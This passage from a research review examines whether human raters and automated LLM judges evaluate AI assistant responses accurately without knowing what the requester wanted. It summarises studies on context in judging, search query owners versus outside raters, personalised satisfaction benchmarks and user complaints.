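Finally, the requesters were not real. A real person who wants a Swiss itinerary may have one firm requirement and no opinion on the other eight, but the raters saw nine answers that appeared equally important. The 5 to 7 points therefore may not reliably predict what would happen if raters knew what actual requesters wanted.

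### Using what the requester actually said

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took 40 real conversations from a collection in which one person looks for a film and another recommends some. Crowdworkers rated one of the recommender's messages from each conversation, answering the same questions whatever context they saw. Some saw only the current exchange, some also saw three earlier messages, and some saw seven, which was usually the whole conversation up to that point.

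Three crowdworkers rated each message on each question. For relevance, they decided whether the recommended film met the seeker's request. For usefulness, they rated the message low, moderate or high, and also saw the seeker's next message, which often contained a reaction to the recommendation. In three further conditions, they saw the current exchange with a short text in place of the earlier conversation. The table shows how well they agreed, measured by kappa.

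| Context in addition to the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Full earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The seeker's own statement of what they wanted | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A statement of the seeker's goal by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as the crowdworkers saw more of the conversation. A seeker usually names a genre or a favourite film early on, and a crowdworker who has missed that has to guess whether a recommendation is any good. Agreement on usefulness rose at first and then fell. According to Siro and colleagues, the full conversation sometimes contradicted the seeker's reaction. For example, a seeker might say they plan to watch a recommended film after mentioning earlier that they had already seen it. Only crowdworkers who have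 read the earlier message have to decide which statement to believe.

With 40 dialogues, a kappa of about 0.6 has a margin of error of very roughly 0.2 in either direction. The fall in agreement on usefulness could easily be due to chance, and even the rise in agreement on relevance may be.

The ratings also changed. Crowdworkers who saw no earlier messages rated more of the recommendations as relevant and more as useful. Siro and colleagues explain that these raters had no grounds for marking a response down, so they assumed it suited the seeker. The previous section listed this benefit of the doubt as an effect that pairwise comparisons would hide.

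The final relevance label given without earlier messages matched the one given with the full conversation in 61 percent of cases. For usefulness, the two labels matched in only 15 percent. Random labels, with the three levels used equally often, would match a third of the time. Because the usefulness figure is so far below that, it suggests that the full conversation shifted those ratings in a consistent direction rather than only adding noise.

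A single sentence in which the seeker said what they wanted produced slightly higher agreement than the full conversation did, on both questions, and took much less time to read. Siro and colleagues found these sentences by searching the first few messages for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". GPT-4's restatement of the goal produced lower agreement than no extra context at all. The researchers found that the model sometimes misrepresented the order of the conversation and the user's wording, and crowdworkers complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

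Crowdworkers were also stricter when they saw the seeker's own words. They rated 60 percent of the recommendations not useful, compared with 47.5 percent when they saw GPT-4's statement of the goal and 45 percent when they saw its summary. We don't know whether the stricter ratings were more accurate, because the seekers never rated the recommendations. Siro and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers who saw the seeker's statement sometimes agreed on the wrong label. Film seekers in this collection also tend to want the same thing throughout a conversation. If the goal changed halfway, the opening request would mislead a rater.

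### Advice that is safe for some people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied health and financial advice, where giving a response the benefit of the doubt can do more harm than it does when the subject is films. They adapted questions from Reddit that anyone might ask and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of possible clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

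An automated judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The two prompts used the same scoring steps and differed little apart from the client's profile, so the effect of the added information is easier to separate from the effect of the procedure than in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which the scale defines as safe. The same answers scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability and about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable clients.

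Requesters only partly close this gap when they mention their circumstances. In a second study, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question and collected new answers. The safety score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without any information about the client. The choice of facts made little difference, because the facts people said they would disclose were nearly the same as those the professionals considered most relevant. So even when a request contains substantial context, a rater who sees only the request can overrate the answer.

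It is hard to say how much of the two-point drop reflects real danger, because the researchers did not check the judge against doctors or financial advisers. They also did not test an irrelevant profile, and a judge that reads about debt and illness might mark down any advice. The drop appeared for all three models, which fits either explanation. If every model loses two points, their ranking stays the same, so comparing them would not reveal a risk that they all pose to some clients.

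Malaviya and colleagues saw a milder version of the pattern when they had Gemini 1.5 Pro score how relevant GPT-4o's default responses, written without context, were to different kinds of requesters. The scores were higher for people from Western cultures, people with high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings of a small sample correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28), so the income finding needs more support.

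### Do judges use the context they are given?

The experiments so far compare raters who have context with raters who don't. But a rater who has the context can still ignore or misread it. Several recent studies test for this in automated judges, whose input researchers can control exactly.

The clearest effect of intent appears in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, a study of questions about Indian mutual funds by Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026). They point out that a question such as "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has several correct answers, so an answer can quote a real figure and still be wrong for the person who asked. For example, over the same three years, the version of the fund that investors buy directly returned 14.72 percent a year, while the version sold through distributors returned 13.97 percent.

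The researchers produced such answers by giving language models a single figure under an unclear label. One field called "growth" held a month's change in a fund category's assets, and GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow of money. The actual inflow was about a third as large. Judges then assessed 162 answers. The table shows how GPT-6.1 Sol judged the 70 wrong answers to vague questions and 61 acceptable answers, which include those that pointed out the ambiguity or asked the user a question.

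| Did the judge know what the user meant? | What else it saw besides the question and answer | Wrong answers passed (of 70) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing | 4 | 15 |
| Yes | The data | 28 | 15 |
| Yes | The data and what each field means | 0 | 23 |
| No | The data | 48 | 15 |
| No | The data and what each field means | 42 | 17 |

The judge, given the data and the field meanings, passed 42 wrong answers when it wasn't told what the user meant and none when it was. All 42 were true under some other reading of the question, such as the return on a single payment for a user who invests monthly, so better facts alone could not have exposed them.

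This comparison has the same weakness as the one by Malaviya and colleagues, because the judge's instructions changed along with the information it was given. When the judge didn't know the intended meaning, it was instructed to decide whether the response answered the question as asked, and a true answer to one reading of a vague question arguably does. The judge also rejected six more of the acceptable answers when it knew the intended meaning.

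Partial context may mislead a judge, as the second row of the table shows. A judge that was told what the user meant passed 4 wrong answers when it was given no data and 28 when it was given data without an explanation of the fields. A figure that matches the data looks well supported even if it measures the wrong thing. Yadav and colleagues noticed this increase only after the experiment, so it needs a planned test.

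Extra text might also sway a judge regardless of what it contains. The other experiments didn't control for this, but Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) did in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They asked 13 judges whether user requests were safe. Some requests contained slang or referred to events after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know. Each judge saw the request alone, with an explanation of the unfamiliar term, or with an explanation meant for a different request. The right explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The wrong explanation made no notable difference, so the improvement came from the information itself.

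On a second set of requests, in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations did not consistently help, and the judges kept more than 70 percent of their verdicts. They may still have considered the context. They probably knew most of the terms already, and a judge that is already right has no reason to change its verdict.

The judges did worse when the context contradicted what they had learned in training. Alloula and colleagues rewrote the safety policy so that, for example, any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe and any mention of self-harm counted as safe. On the multilingual requests, the new policies should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5 percent. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and kept the same definitions, the judges adapted more than twice as well. The judges could evidently follow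 the new rules, but had trouble applying them to words whose meaning they had already learned.

No one in this study rated helpfulness, but the result suggests a problem for ratings of ordinary responses. A judge told that a requester wants three blunt sentences with no headings may still reward a well-organised response if its training has given it an equally firm idea of what a good response looks like.

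Context can also be difficult to apply when nothing in it conflicts with training. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) gave judges a user's earlier conversations, a new request and a response. The judges had to decide whether the response used the relevant facts about the user, neglected something that applied, or used something that no longer applied. In one example, a user who had insisted on online-only options later preferred a mixture of online and in-person. A response that offers only online options relies on a real but outdated preference.

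The researchers wrote the good and bad responses in each pair to be similar in style, completeness and factual accuracy, so polish should have had little influence. On a sample that people also judged, they recognised 94.4 percent of the responses that neglected something relevant, while the best reported model judge recognised 63.9 percent. Across the model judges, 26.6 percent of these responses received the opposite diagnosis, that they had used information which did not apply. Highlighting the relevant messages helped only slightly, so the judges mainly had trouble working out what the information meant for the response, rather than finding it. The judges included Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are older than the GPT-6.1 Sol judge in the mutual fund study, and newer models may do better.

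*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses source documents as the context and gives judges no information about the requester. The study is still useful here because it gives judges exact criteria in a fixed order. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, contains 2,000 pairs of responses. A judge should first check whether the documents contain an answer, then prefer the response that is more faithful to them, then the more complete one and, if the two are still tied, the more concise one. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, and scored a point only if it chose correctly both times. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for random choices.

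o1's accuracy varied with the type of pair. It correctly preferred a real answer to a refusal 96.0 percent of the time when the documents contained the answer, but correctly preferred the refusal only 48.4 percent of the time when they didn't. When both responses to a question were faithful and complete, o1 chose the more concise one just 15.3 percent of the time, well below chance. The concise responses in these pairs averaged 116 tokens and the longer ones 281. The researchers had created many of the longer ones by padding good answers with quotations from the documents. SFRJudge-70B, a judge trained for the task, reached 44.7 percent on the same pairs, so the weakness varies between judges.

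The judges sometimes made the correct choice for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check the explanations of six judges, and accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only choices made for the right reason counted as correct. The researchers also replaced the full list of priorities with the single criterion that mattered for each pair. This helped most with concise answers and justified refusals, where the judges had been weakest, but the overall gains were small.

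## Do the people who asked judge better than outsiders?

The raters in the previous section mostly judged for requesters whom the researchers had invented or could no longer ask. A more direct test is to have real requesters rate the responses and compare their ratings with outsiders' ratings. Search engine researchers have made this comparison for decades. In a large test at Google, people judged results for their own searches only slightly better than strangers did. Studies of AI assistants find much wider disagreement between users and outsiders, though they rarely show who is right.

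### Experts, originators and outsiders in web search

Search companies pay raters to judge how relevant web pages are to a query. The query usually comes from a log of past searches, so the rater sees a few words and can't ask the searcher what they wanted.

*How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008) compared ordinary raters ("generalists") with specialists on queries about programming and biomedicine. The generalists' ratings were shallower and less accurate. Generalists also disagreed about what the queries meant significantly more often than specialists did, and they often appeared to "give up" and rely on surface features, such as whether the page contained the query's words.

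The model of a rational rater predicts this, because people who can't judge fit rely on something they can see. But the generalists lacked knowledge of both the subject and the searcher's goal, and either gap could have caused the problem. *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reviews these early studies and reports that the generalists' ratings improved when they received statements of intent written by experts. So at least part of their difficulty was working out what the searcher wanted. The experts hadn't made the searches either, so their statements were informed guesses.

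*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of judges: experts who had thought up the search topics, experts who hadn't, and non-experts who hadn't thought up the topics. Agreement between the groups was low. Switching from one group's judgments to another's changed the search systems' scores and ranking slightly but consistently.

The paper's abstract exists in two versions. Both present the originators as the preferred judges, but they interpret these small differences in opposite ways. In the copy on Microsoft's website, the outsiders "may not be able to substitute for topic and task experts". In the copy on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, which lists the authors as Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), the outsiders "may be able to substitute", with some caution.

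Other researchers were less concerned about using outsiders. In 2000, Ellen Voorhees studied data from TREC, a series of search competitions run by NIST. Raters often disagreed about which news articles were relevant to a topic, and their judgments had an overlap of only 0.36, where 1 would mean they were identical. Yet the ranking of the search systems barely changed when she swapped one rater's judgments for another's. Kendall's tau, a measure of the correlation between rankings, was 0.89, which means that about 95 percent of the pairs of systems kept their order.

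*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with modern search systems. Eight search researchers rejudged passages for 43 queries from Microsoft Bing's logs, two to each query. Their agreement with the original raters was even lower, with an overlap of 0.15 on a four-grade scale, but tau was again about 0.9.

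Neither study provides much evidence about raters who don't know the goal. The TREC topics came with a description and a longer narrative, together about 85 words on average, so Voorhees's outside raters had a written account of what the originator wanted. Parry and colleagues' raters had only the query, and some couldn't tell whether "dog day afternoon meaning" referred to the phrase or the film. But the original raters hadn't typed these queries into Bing either, so the stable rankings show that one outsider can replace another, but not whether an outsider can replace the requester.

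Rankings can stay the same despite so much disagreement because errors average out over many queries, as long as they are equally likely to help any system. Errors don't average out if outsiders share a preference that one system satisfies better than the rest. A search engine that relied heavily on matching keywords would benefit from the generalists' habit on many specialist queries. Similarly, if outsiders rely on polish, a model that writes polished responses will gain on most requests, and adding more requests won't correct the ranking.

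Even in Parry and colleagues' data, some parts of the ranking were less stable than others. Systems built on large language models changed rank more than other systems did, and often dropped under the new judgments. Some of them were among the best systems, and their scores were close together. A developer will find it harder to tell which of two strong models is better than to separate strong models from weak ones.

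### Google's test of query owners

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) invited a large pool of paid raters in the United States to look through their Google history and submit one search they had made for personal reasons. They did this seven times over 19 weeks, which gave them 23,530 queries with known owners.

Over the next seven weeks, they ran six experiments on parts of this collection. A rater saw a query and two lists of ten search results, side by side in random order, and picked "the side you would prefer if you were the user issuing the query", or neither. Each rater received any of their own queries that were in the experiment, plus five from other people. The queries weren't labelled as their own or someone else's, so raters could recognise their own only from memory.

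The same pool of people served as both owners and outsiders, with the same instructions and lists, so differences in skill or training are unlikely to explain the results.

The researchers also needed to know which list was better. In five of the experiments, they made one list worse on purpose, relying on Google's ranking being better, on average, than a rearranged version of it. A rater scored +1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse one.

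Owners scored higher on average than outsiders in all five experiments, by 0.003 to 0.049. The table shows how the researchers made the worse list and how many raters of each kind they would need to establish that the other list was better.

| Experiment | What made one list worse | Owners needed | Outsiders needed | Reduction | Was the gap between owners and outsiders significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
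| 1 | After the same first result, it had results 42–50 instead of 12–20 | 19 | 24 | 21% | Yes |
| 2 | Two results from places 2–5 changed places with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 | 41% | Yes |
| 3 | Results 11 and 12 moved up to places 2 and 3 | 60 | 60 | 0% | No |
| 4 | Result 21 moved up to place 5 in a list of results 1 and 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% | No |
| 5 | Google had searched for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% | Yes |

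The differences in score are small. A rater who switches from the worse list to the better one raises their score by 2, so a gap of 0.049 is equivalent to about 2.5 raters in every 100 switching. Even a small gap can greatly reduce the number of raters needed, because that number is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the average score. Who does the rating therefore matters most when the two things being compared are nearly equal and average scores are close to zero. If outsiders score 0.05 on average and owners score 0.09, a comparison needs only (0.05/0.09)², or 31 percent, as many owners as outsiders. If outsiders score 0.35 and owners 0.39, it needs 81 percent as many.

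Experiment 5, which used the 4,870 queries with at least five words, is the most relevant to AI responses. For the query "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", one list of results came from searching the full query and the other from searching "Chase Freedom double warranty". All raters saw the full query, but only its owner knew how much "Mastercard" mattered. The second list may contain good pages for a slightly different request.

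Outsiders also went wrong differently in experiments 1 and 5. In experiment 1, where one list came from much further down Google's ranking, outsiders chose the worse list about as often as owners did but more often had no preference. In experiment 5, they had no preference about as often as owners but chose the worse list more often. This fits the idea that a list can look good to an outsider because it answers a question similar to the owner's, though Chouldechova and Mease didn't test why the pattern changed.

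Owners may also have chosen the better list because it looked familiar. In experiments 2, 3 and 5, that list was Google's normal first page, which the owner had probably seen when making the search. In experiment 1, both lists differed from the normal page in every place after the first, and owners still did significantly better. Familiarity therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may have inflated the gap in experiment 5.

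Experiment 6 compared two versions of Google's actual search algorithm, using 4,420 queries. No one knew in advance which version was better. Google's ordinary raters had disliked the change in earlier tests, while live traffic data had been much closer to neutral. In the experiment, outsiders also disliked the change, while owners were close to neutral, and the difference between the two groups was significant. This suggests that owners represent real users better, but it is a single case. Google also did not publish the traffic data or say what the change was, and Chouldechova and Mease admit that they can't make the argument convincing without those details.

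The test may understate the advantage of owners. The researchers asked raters not to submit highly personal queries, and the queries they chose contained about half as many spelling mistakes as ordinary Google searches, so the collection probably leans toward clear requests. Weeks or months could pass between the original search and the rating, long enough for owners to forget what they had wanted. Owners could also lose points for being right, because someone with an unusual need could have good reason to reject the list that was better on average and would score −1 for it.

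The results also can't show how much of the advantage comes from knowing the goal. Someone who searches for a credit card's warranty has probably read about the card already, so owners tend to know more about the subject too. Chouldechova and Mease point out that in the earlier study by Bailey and colleagues, the originators agreed more with outside experts than with non-expert outsiders. If knowledge of the subject accounts for part of the gap, telling an outsider the goal would close only the rest.

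Chouldechova and Mease expected the difference to grow as search engines personalised their results. They thought outsiders' ratings might then become useless for many experiments, because outsiders would be judging a list made for someone else. Outside raters have the same problem when they judge the responses of AI assistants that adapt to their users.

### Researchers with their own questions

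*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on the scientific literature for a particular researcher. The tool first writes a profile of the researcher's interests, knowledge and style, based on papers the researcher selects. When the researcher asks a question, the tool proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a topic. It then writes the report using the proposals the researcher accepts.

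The team first tested the tool on simulated users and had an automated judge rate the proposals. Given a simulated user's profile, the judge preferred personalised proposals to generic ones more than 91 percent of the time, whichever of four models wrote them. In a pilot with five real researchers, however, the participants liked personalised and generic proposals about equally often, roughly 60 percent of the time. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but they clearly didn't share the judge's strong preference. A judge that has just read a profile can easily see which proposals match it, but a researcher also has to decide whether a match is useful for the question at hand.

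For the main study, the team interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each. Each scientist brought five papers and three questions of their own, then talked through their reactions while using the tool. They rated the statements in their profiles, the proposals and how the reports carried out the proposals. They were satisfied with 73 percent of what they rated. One team member then reviewed all 1,044 judgments and sorted the complaints. The table gives the nine most common flaws and each one's share of the complaints about the relevant part of the tool.

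| Part of the tool | Flaw | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Used terms or details that didn't fit the person's field | 27.6% |
| | Applied something to all their work that was true of only part of it | 17.9% |
| | Presented a habit of the whole field as personal to them | 12.8% |
| | Drew a false contrast ("You are X, not Y", when they were Y) | 12.2% |
| Proposals | Too narrow, so the report would leave out too much | 43.8% |
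| | Strayed from the purpose of the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| | Ignored part of what the accepted proposal required | 22.8% |

The team's automated measures had missed all nine, but an outsider might still have found some of them. An outsider could check whether a report ignored an instruction, and the measures already checked how well reports followed the proposals. Other flaws depend on facts that only the user has. Whether a proposal is too narrow, for instance, depends on how much the user already knows and what they plan to do with the report.

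Requesters also care about presentation. A quarter of their complaints about reports concerned style or format, such as a preference for bullet points. But their most common complaint was vagueness. A vague report can still read well, and an outsider who wanted only a general idea of the subject might not object to it.

To find out whether judges could have detected the flaws if asked, the team tested four language models. For each flaw, they took the outputs that users had disliked for that reason and matched each with two outputs that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one similar in style. Each judge received the same material as the user, plus a definition of the flaw and six worked examples, and predicted whether the user had been satisfied. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time.

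No judge did significantly better than this on any flaw. Giving the judges fewer examples, or asking about overall satisfaction instead of a particular flaw, made little difference. The user's papers and question were evidently not enough for the judges to predict what the user would think of the result.

The judges' predictions could still carry information. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 60 percent of the disliked outputs and 65 percent of the liked ones. Its verdicts are informative because it flags disliked outputs much more often than liked ones, but it is right only 63 percent of the time overall. A judge that always answers "satisfied" does better, because it is right about two-thirds of the time. The tests were also small, with a minimum of 50 examples per flaw. With 50 examples, a judge would need to be right about 80 percent of the time or more to be distinguishable from the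 two-thirds baseline after the team's correction for testing several judges. Balepur and colleagues add that a model trained on real users' ratings might succeed where these ready-made judges failed.

The study had no human outsiders, so it can't show whether another computer scientist would have predicted the ratings better. For that, we need studies in which users and outsiders rated the same conversations.

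### Users and outsiders on the same conversations

For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected 314 conversations between crowdworkers and two chatbots, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In half of them, the worker described an emotional experience and the chatbot tried to respond with empathy. In the other half, the worker asked about a topic such as the piano. Afterwards, workers rated how much they liked the conversation, how consistent the chatbot was and how similar its style was to their own. Three outsiders then answered the same questions about 96 of the conversations, with instructions to answer as if they were the user.

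The outsiders were poor at putting themselves in the user's place. Their average rating of how much they liked a conversation had a correlation of 0.14 with the user's rating for the emotional conversations, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 0.35 for the informational ones. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly.)

Outsiders' ratings matched users' ratings even less well on style. Users who felt that the chatbot talked like them usually liked the conversation, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 in the two settings. But the correlation between outsiders' and users' ratings of how alike the two styles were was −0.28 in the emotional conversations and 0.01 in the informational ones. In one example, a user mentioned having been ready to do their taxes. The chatbot guessed that something unexpected had come up, then that the user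 had left it late, and was wrong both times. The user rated the similarity of style 2 out of 5, while the outsiders' average was 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adapt to the chatbot's casual tone, while the outsiders noticed that the two ended up sounding alike. The user may also have been annoyed by the wrong guesses and marked the chatbot down on everything.

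Outsiders did better when they rated something they could observe in the text. In the informational conversations, their ratings of the chatbot's consistency correlated at 0.47 with how much users liked the conversation, compared with 0.35 for their ratings of how much they would have liked it themselves. With only 46 conversations, this difference could be due to chance. The difference was also negligible in the emotional conversations, where the correlations were 0.17 and 0.14.

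Part of the gap between users and outsiders comes from noise, because the outsiders also disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was below 0.25 on every question. At that level, the average of three outsiders' ratings could reach a correlation of at most about 0.7 with a perfectly reliable rating from the user. More outsiders per conversation would raise that limit. The conversations also had no practical purpose, so the study can't show whether outsiders would misjudge a response to someone who needed something done.

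Numaya and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the similarity of style. In the informational conversations, its scores correlated at 0.27 with how much users liked the conversation and at 0.47 with how much outsiders did. So an automated judge that appears accurate when developers check it against outside raters may be less accurate about users. However, the comparison somewhat favours the outsiders, because the average of their three ratings contains less random error than a single user's rating.

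In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ninety people, many of them students, used AI assistants in Chinese to plan recipes, gifts, trips or a course of study. They scored each of the assistant's messages from 1 to 5, which produced 6,474 scores. The outsiders were automated judges built on Qwen3-8B, a small model.

Judges that had the conversation but no information about the user's past ratings predicted the user's scores poorly. Five versions, with different instructions and examples, had correlations between 0.13 and 0.21 with the users' scores. Wang and colleagues then gave the judge a summary of the user's ratings in other kinds of task, which described how generously the user scored, what format they preferred, and what separated satisfactory messages from unsatisfactory ones. With this summary, and with the judge's scores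 adjusted to match the user's usual spread, the correlation rose to 0.36.

Most of this improvement may come from knowing how generous each user is, which has little to do with understanding what they want from a particular response. If one person gives mostly fives and another mostly threes, a judge can achieve a respectable correlation across the whole group by repeating each person's usual score, without reading any messages. A much simpler method, which copied the score the user had given to a similar message, reached 0.33.

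The fuller summary was more useful for finding messages that users were dissatisfied with. A judge using it had an F1 score of 0.37, compared with 0.24 for copying past scores and 0.30 for the best judge without the user's history. The judge needs to recognise what bothers a particular person for this task, and the details in the summary seem to have helped.

A stronger model improved the predictions only a little. With the summary and the adjustment, GPT-5.4-mini reached a correlation of 0.42 in a test on 20 of the users. Wang and colleagues didn't report how a stronger model does without the user's history, so a better judge may need less help than Qwen3-8B did.

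Research on emotions offers a limited analogy. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users submitted their own posts and labelled the emotions they had expressed, choosing from 27 emotions or "neutral". Six outsiders labelled each of the 729 posts. Three matched the post's writer in age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

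The outsiders often missed emotions the authors said they had felt. Their average F1 score was 0.32 when they had a similar background to the author and 0.28 when they didn't, a statistically significant but small difference. Five language models averaged 0.40, mainly because they found more of the emotions the authors had reported.

Rating AI responses differs from identifying an author's emotions in two ways. An author's report of their own emotion is close to correct by definition, while a requester can be wrong about whether a response is good. A request also usually gives more information about its purpose than a social media post gives about its author's feelings. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that human outsiders understand an unstated intention better than automated judges do.

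### What requesters get wrong

The studies of AI assistants treat the user's rating as the correct answer. Sakai and colleagues tested this assumption in web search on their own judgments. Seven of the researchers wrote 50 search topics about things they wanted to know, such as whether lilies are poisonous to cats. They judged about 200 web pages for each topic as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant. Two outsiders, a student from a group in Japan and a professional labeller from a Chinese company, judged the same pages.

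All the outsiders saw a sentence describing what the originator wanted. With that help, the professionals' judgments came fairly close to the originators'. When the researchers ranked 18 search systems by each group's judgments, Kendall's tau between the professionals' and originators' rankings was 0.74 on one standard measure of search quality and 0.80 on another. Between the students' and originators' rankings, it was 0.49 and 0.44. The professionals also spent longer on each page, about 41 seconds, compared with 26 for the originators and 21 for the students.

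Sakai and colleagues conclude that the outsiders' motivation and experience may matter more than whether the rater wrote the topic. This is plausible for topics as simple as the price of a PlayStation 5, where one sentence conveys nearly everything the searcher wants. It may not hold for a researcher's question about their own project. The two groups of outsiders also differed in more than effort, and the tau values are imprecise because this comparison used only 25 topics.

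The originators then rechecked 218 pages that they had marked not relevant but both outsiders had marked relevant, with at least one outsider rating the page highly relevant. They changed their minds about 102 (47 percent) and rated 34 highly relevant. Their notes included remarks like "I don't know why I missed this".

These 218 pages were the ones the originators were most likely to have misjudged. The 102 reversals are about 3 percent of the 3,537 pages they had marked as not relevant in the rechecked topics. Rechecking was also easier than the first round, since the originators had about 9 pages per topic instead of 200 and knew that the outsiders had considered these pages relevant. Knowing this may have made them more attentive, but it may also have persuaded them to agree. The total number of mistakes is unknown because they did not recheck pages that they had accepted or that the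 outsiders had also rejected.

In most of the reversals, the originators seem to have overlooked a page that provided what they had wanted all along. For some topics, however, the second look raised doubts about which pages were relevant. The originator who wanted chicken breast recipes, for example, had to decide whether a page of general chicken recipes counted. In such cases the originator hadn't settled the question either, so the outsiders hadn't misunderstood a clear goal.

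The seven originators also varied widely. One reversed 27 of 34 disputed judgments, and another only 2 of 15. Some may have been more careless the first time or more easily persuaded the second time. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat every requester's rating as equally reliable.

Some researchers who used MyScholarQA made a different kind of error because they misunderstood the tool. It highlighted the passages that carried out each proposal they had accepted. When it highlighted nothing for a proposal, they assumed that the literature contained nothing on the subject, but the tool had failed. Knowing their own goal could not help them notice the failure, though an outsider with access to the papers might have noticed it. One participant avoided the more complex proposals until they trusted the tool with simple ones, so their choices partly reflected what they thought it could do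 as well as what they wanted.

Requesters also have to guess how useful a response will be. Several participants expected the tool to save them time, one of them "on the order of days", but Balepur and colleagues warn that such benefits are hard to predict. They recommend following users over longer periods and recording how long tasks take.

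## Do judges notice when the user's problem was not solved?

The previous section's studies of AI assistants mostly treated the user's rating as the correct answer. A stricter standard is whether the response did its job, such as whether an agent changed the order or a revision dealt with the complaint. By that standard, automated judges miss many failures, and people who rate how a conversation felt do no better than chance. Much of this inaccuracy has little to do with hidden goals, though, because judges also overlook ordinary mistakes.

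### Complaints the judge didn't see

When a response falls short, users often say so in their next message, for example by asking the assistant to label the y-axis of a plot. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether such complaints help a model write a better response, using 1,000 complaints from a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations. A model stronger than the one in the conversation answered each original request twice, once from the request alone and once after also reading the original response and the complaint.

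A reward model compared the responses with and without the complaint in its input. The table shows how often it preferred the response in the first column.

| Response | Compared with | Complaint hidden | Complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, using the complaint | Stronger model, from the request alone | 19% | 48% |
| Stronger model, using the complaint | Original response | 61% | 89% |
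| Original model's next reply, after the complaint | Original response | 25% | 58% |
| Stronger model, from the request alone | Original response | 86% | 81% |
| Stronger model, using the complaint | Original model's next reply, after the complaint | 81% | 81% |

The reward model and the responses were the same in both columns, so the complaint must account for the change. In the first three rows, only one response was based on the complaint, and showing the complaint to the reward model raised that response's share by 28 to 33 percentage points. In the last two rows, both responses or neither were based on it, and the share barely changed. This is good evidence that a judge's verdict depends on whether it is shown what the user objected to. But a response based on a complaint may also repeat its wording, and the reward model may simply favour the overlap. A control with complaints from other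 conversations would have tested this.

Liu and colleagues concluded that complaints are a noisy guide for improving models. The reward model rated the response that used the complaint about the same as the one that didn't, even when it was shown the complaint. Training on responses that used complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Complaints were also hard to identify. When the researchers tested their detection method on whole conversations, 39 percent of the messages it flagged as feedback weren't feedback.

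### Fixes that lost to unfixed responses

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users' complaints do help models fix problems, but that judges who don't see the complaints often fail to notice the fixes.

The researchers needed cases with a known error, so they took responses by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard requests about subjects such as software and mathematics. A language model made four flawed copies of each response, planting a different kind of error in each, and wrote a short complaint explaining the fix. In one example, the model removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts from a database, so the command would have deleted every account. People checked 64 of the flawed responses and confirmed that 92 percent were wrong. The researchers also took 1,000 real complaints from public collections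 of conversations.

Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, revised every response, once with the complaint and once without. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the complaint and decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Separately, it picked the better of the two revisions or declared a tie, this time without seeing the complaint.

The complaints helped. In the real conversations, the large model fixed 89 percent of the problems with the complaint and 70 percent without it. The small model fixed 53 percent with it and 26 percent without it. Yet the judge preferred the revisions written without the complaint, by 55 to 33 percent for the large model and 52 to 35 percent for the small one.

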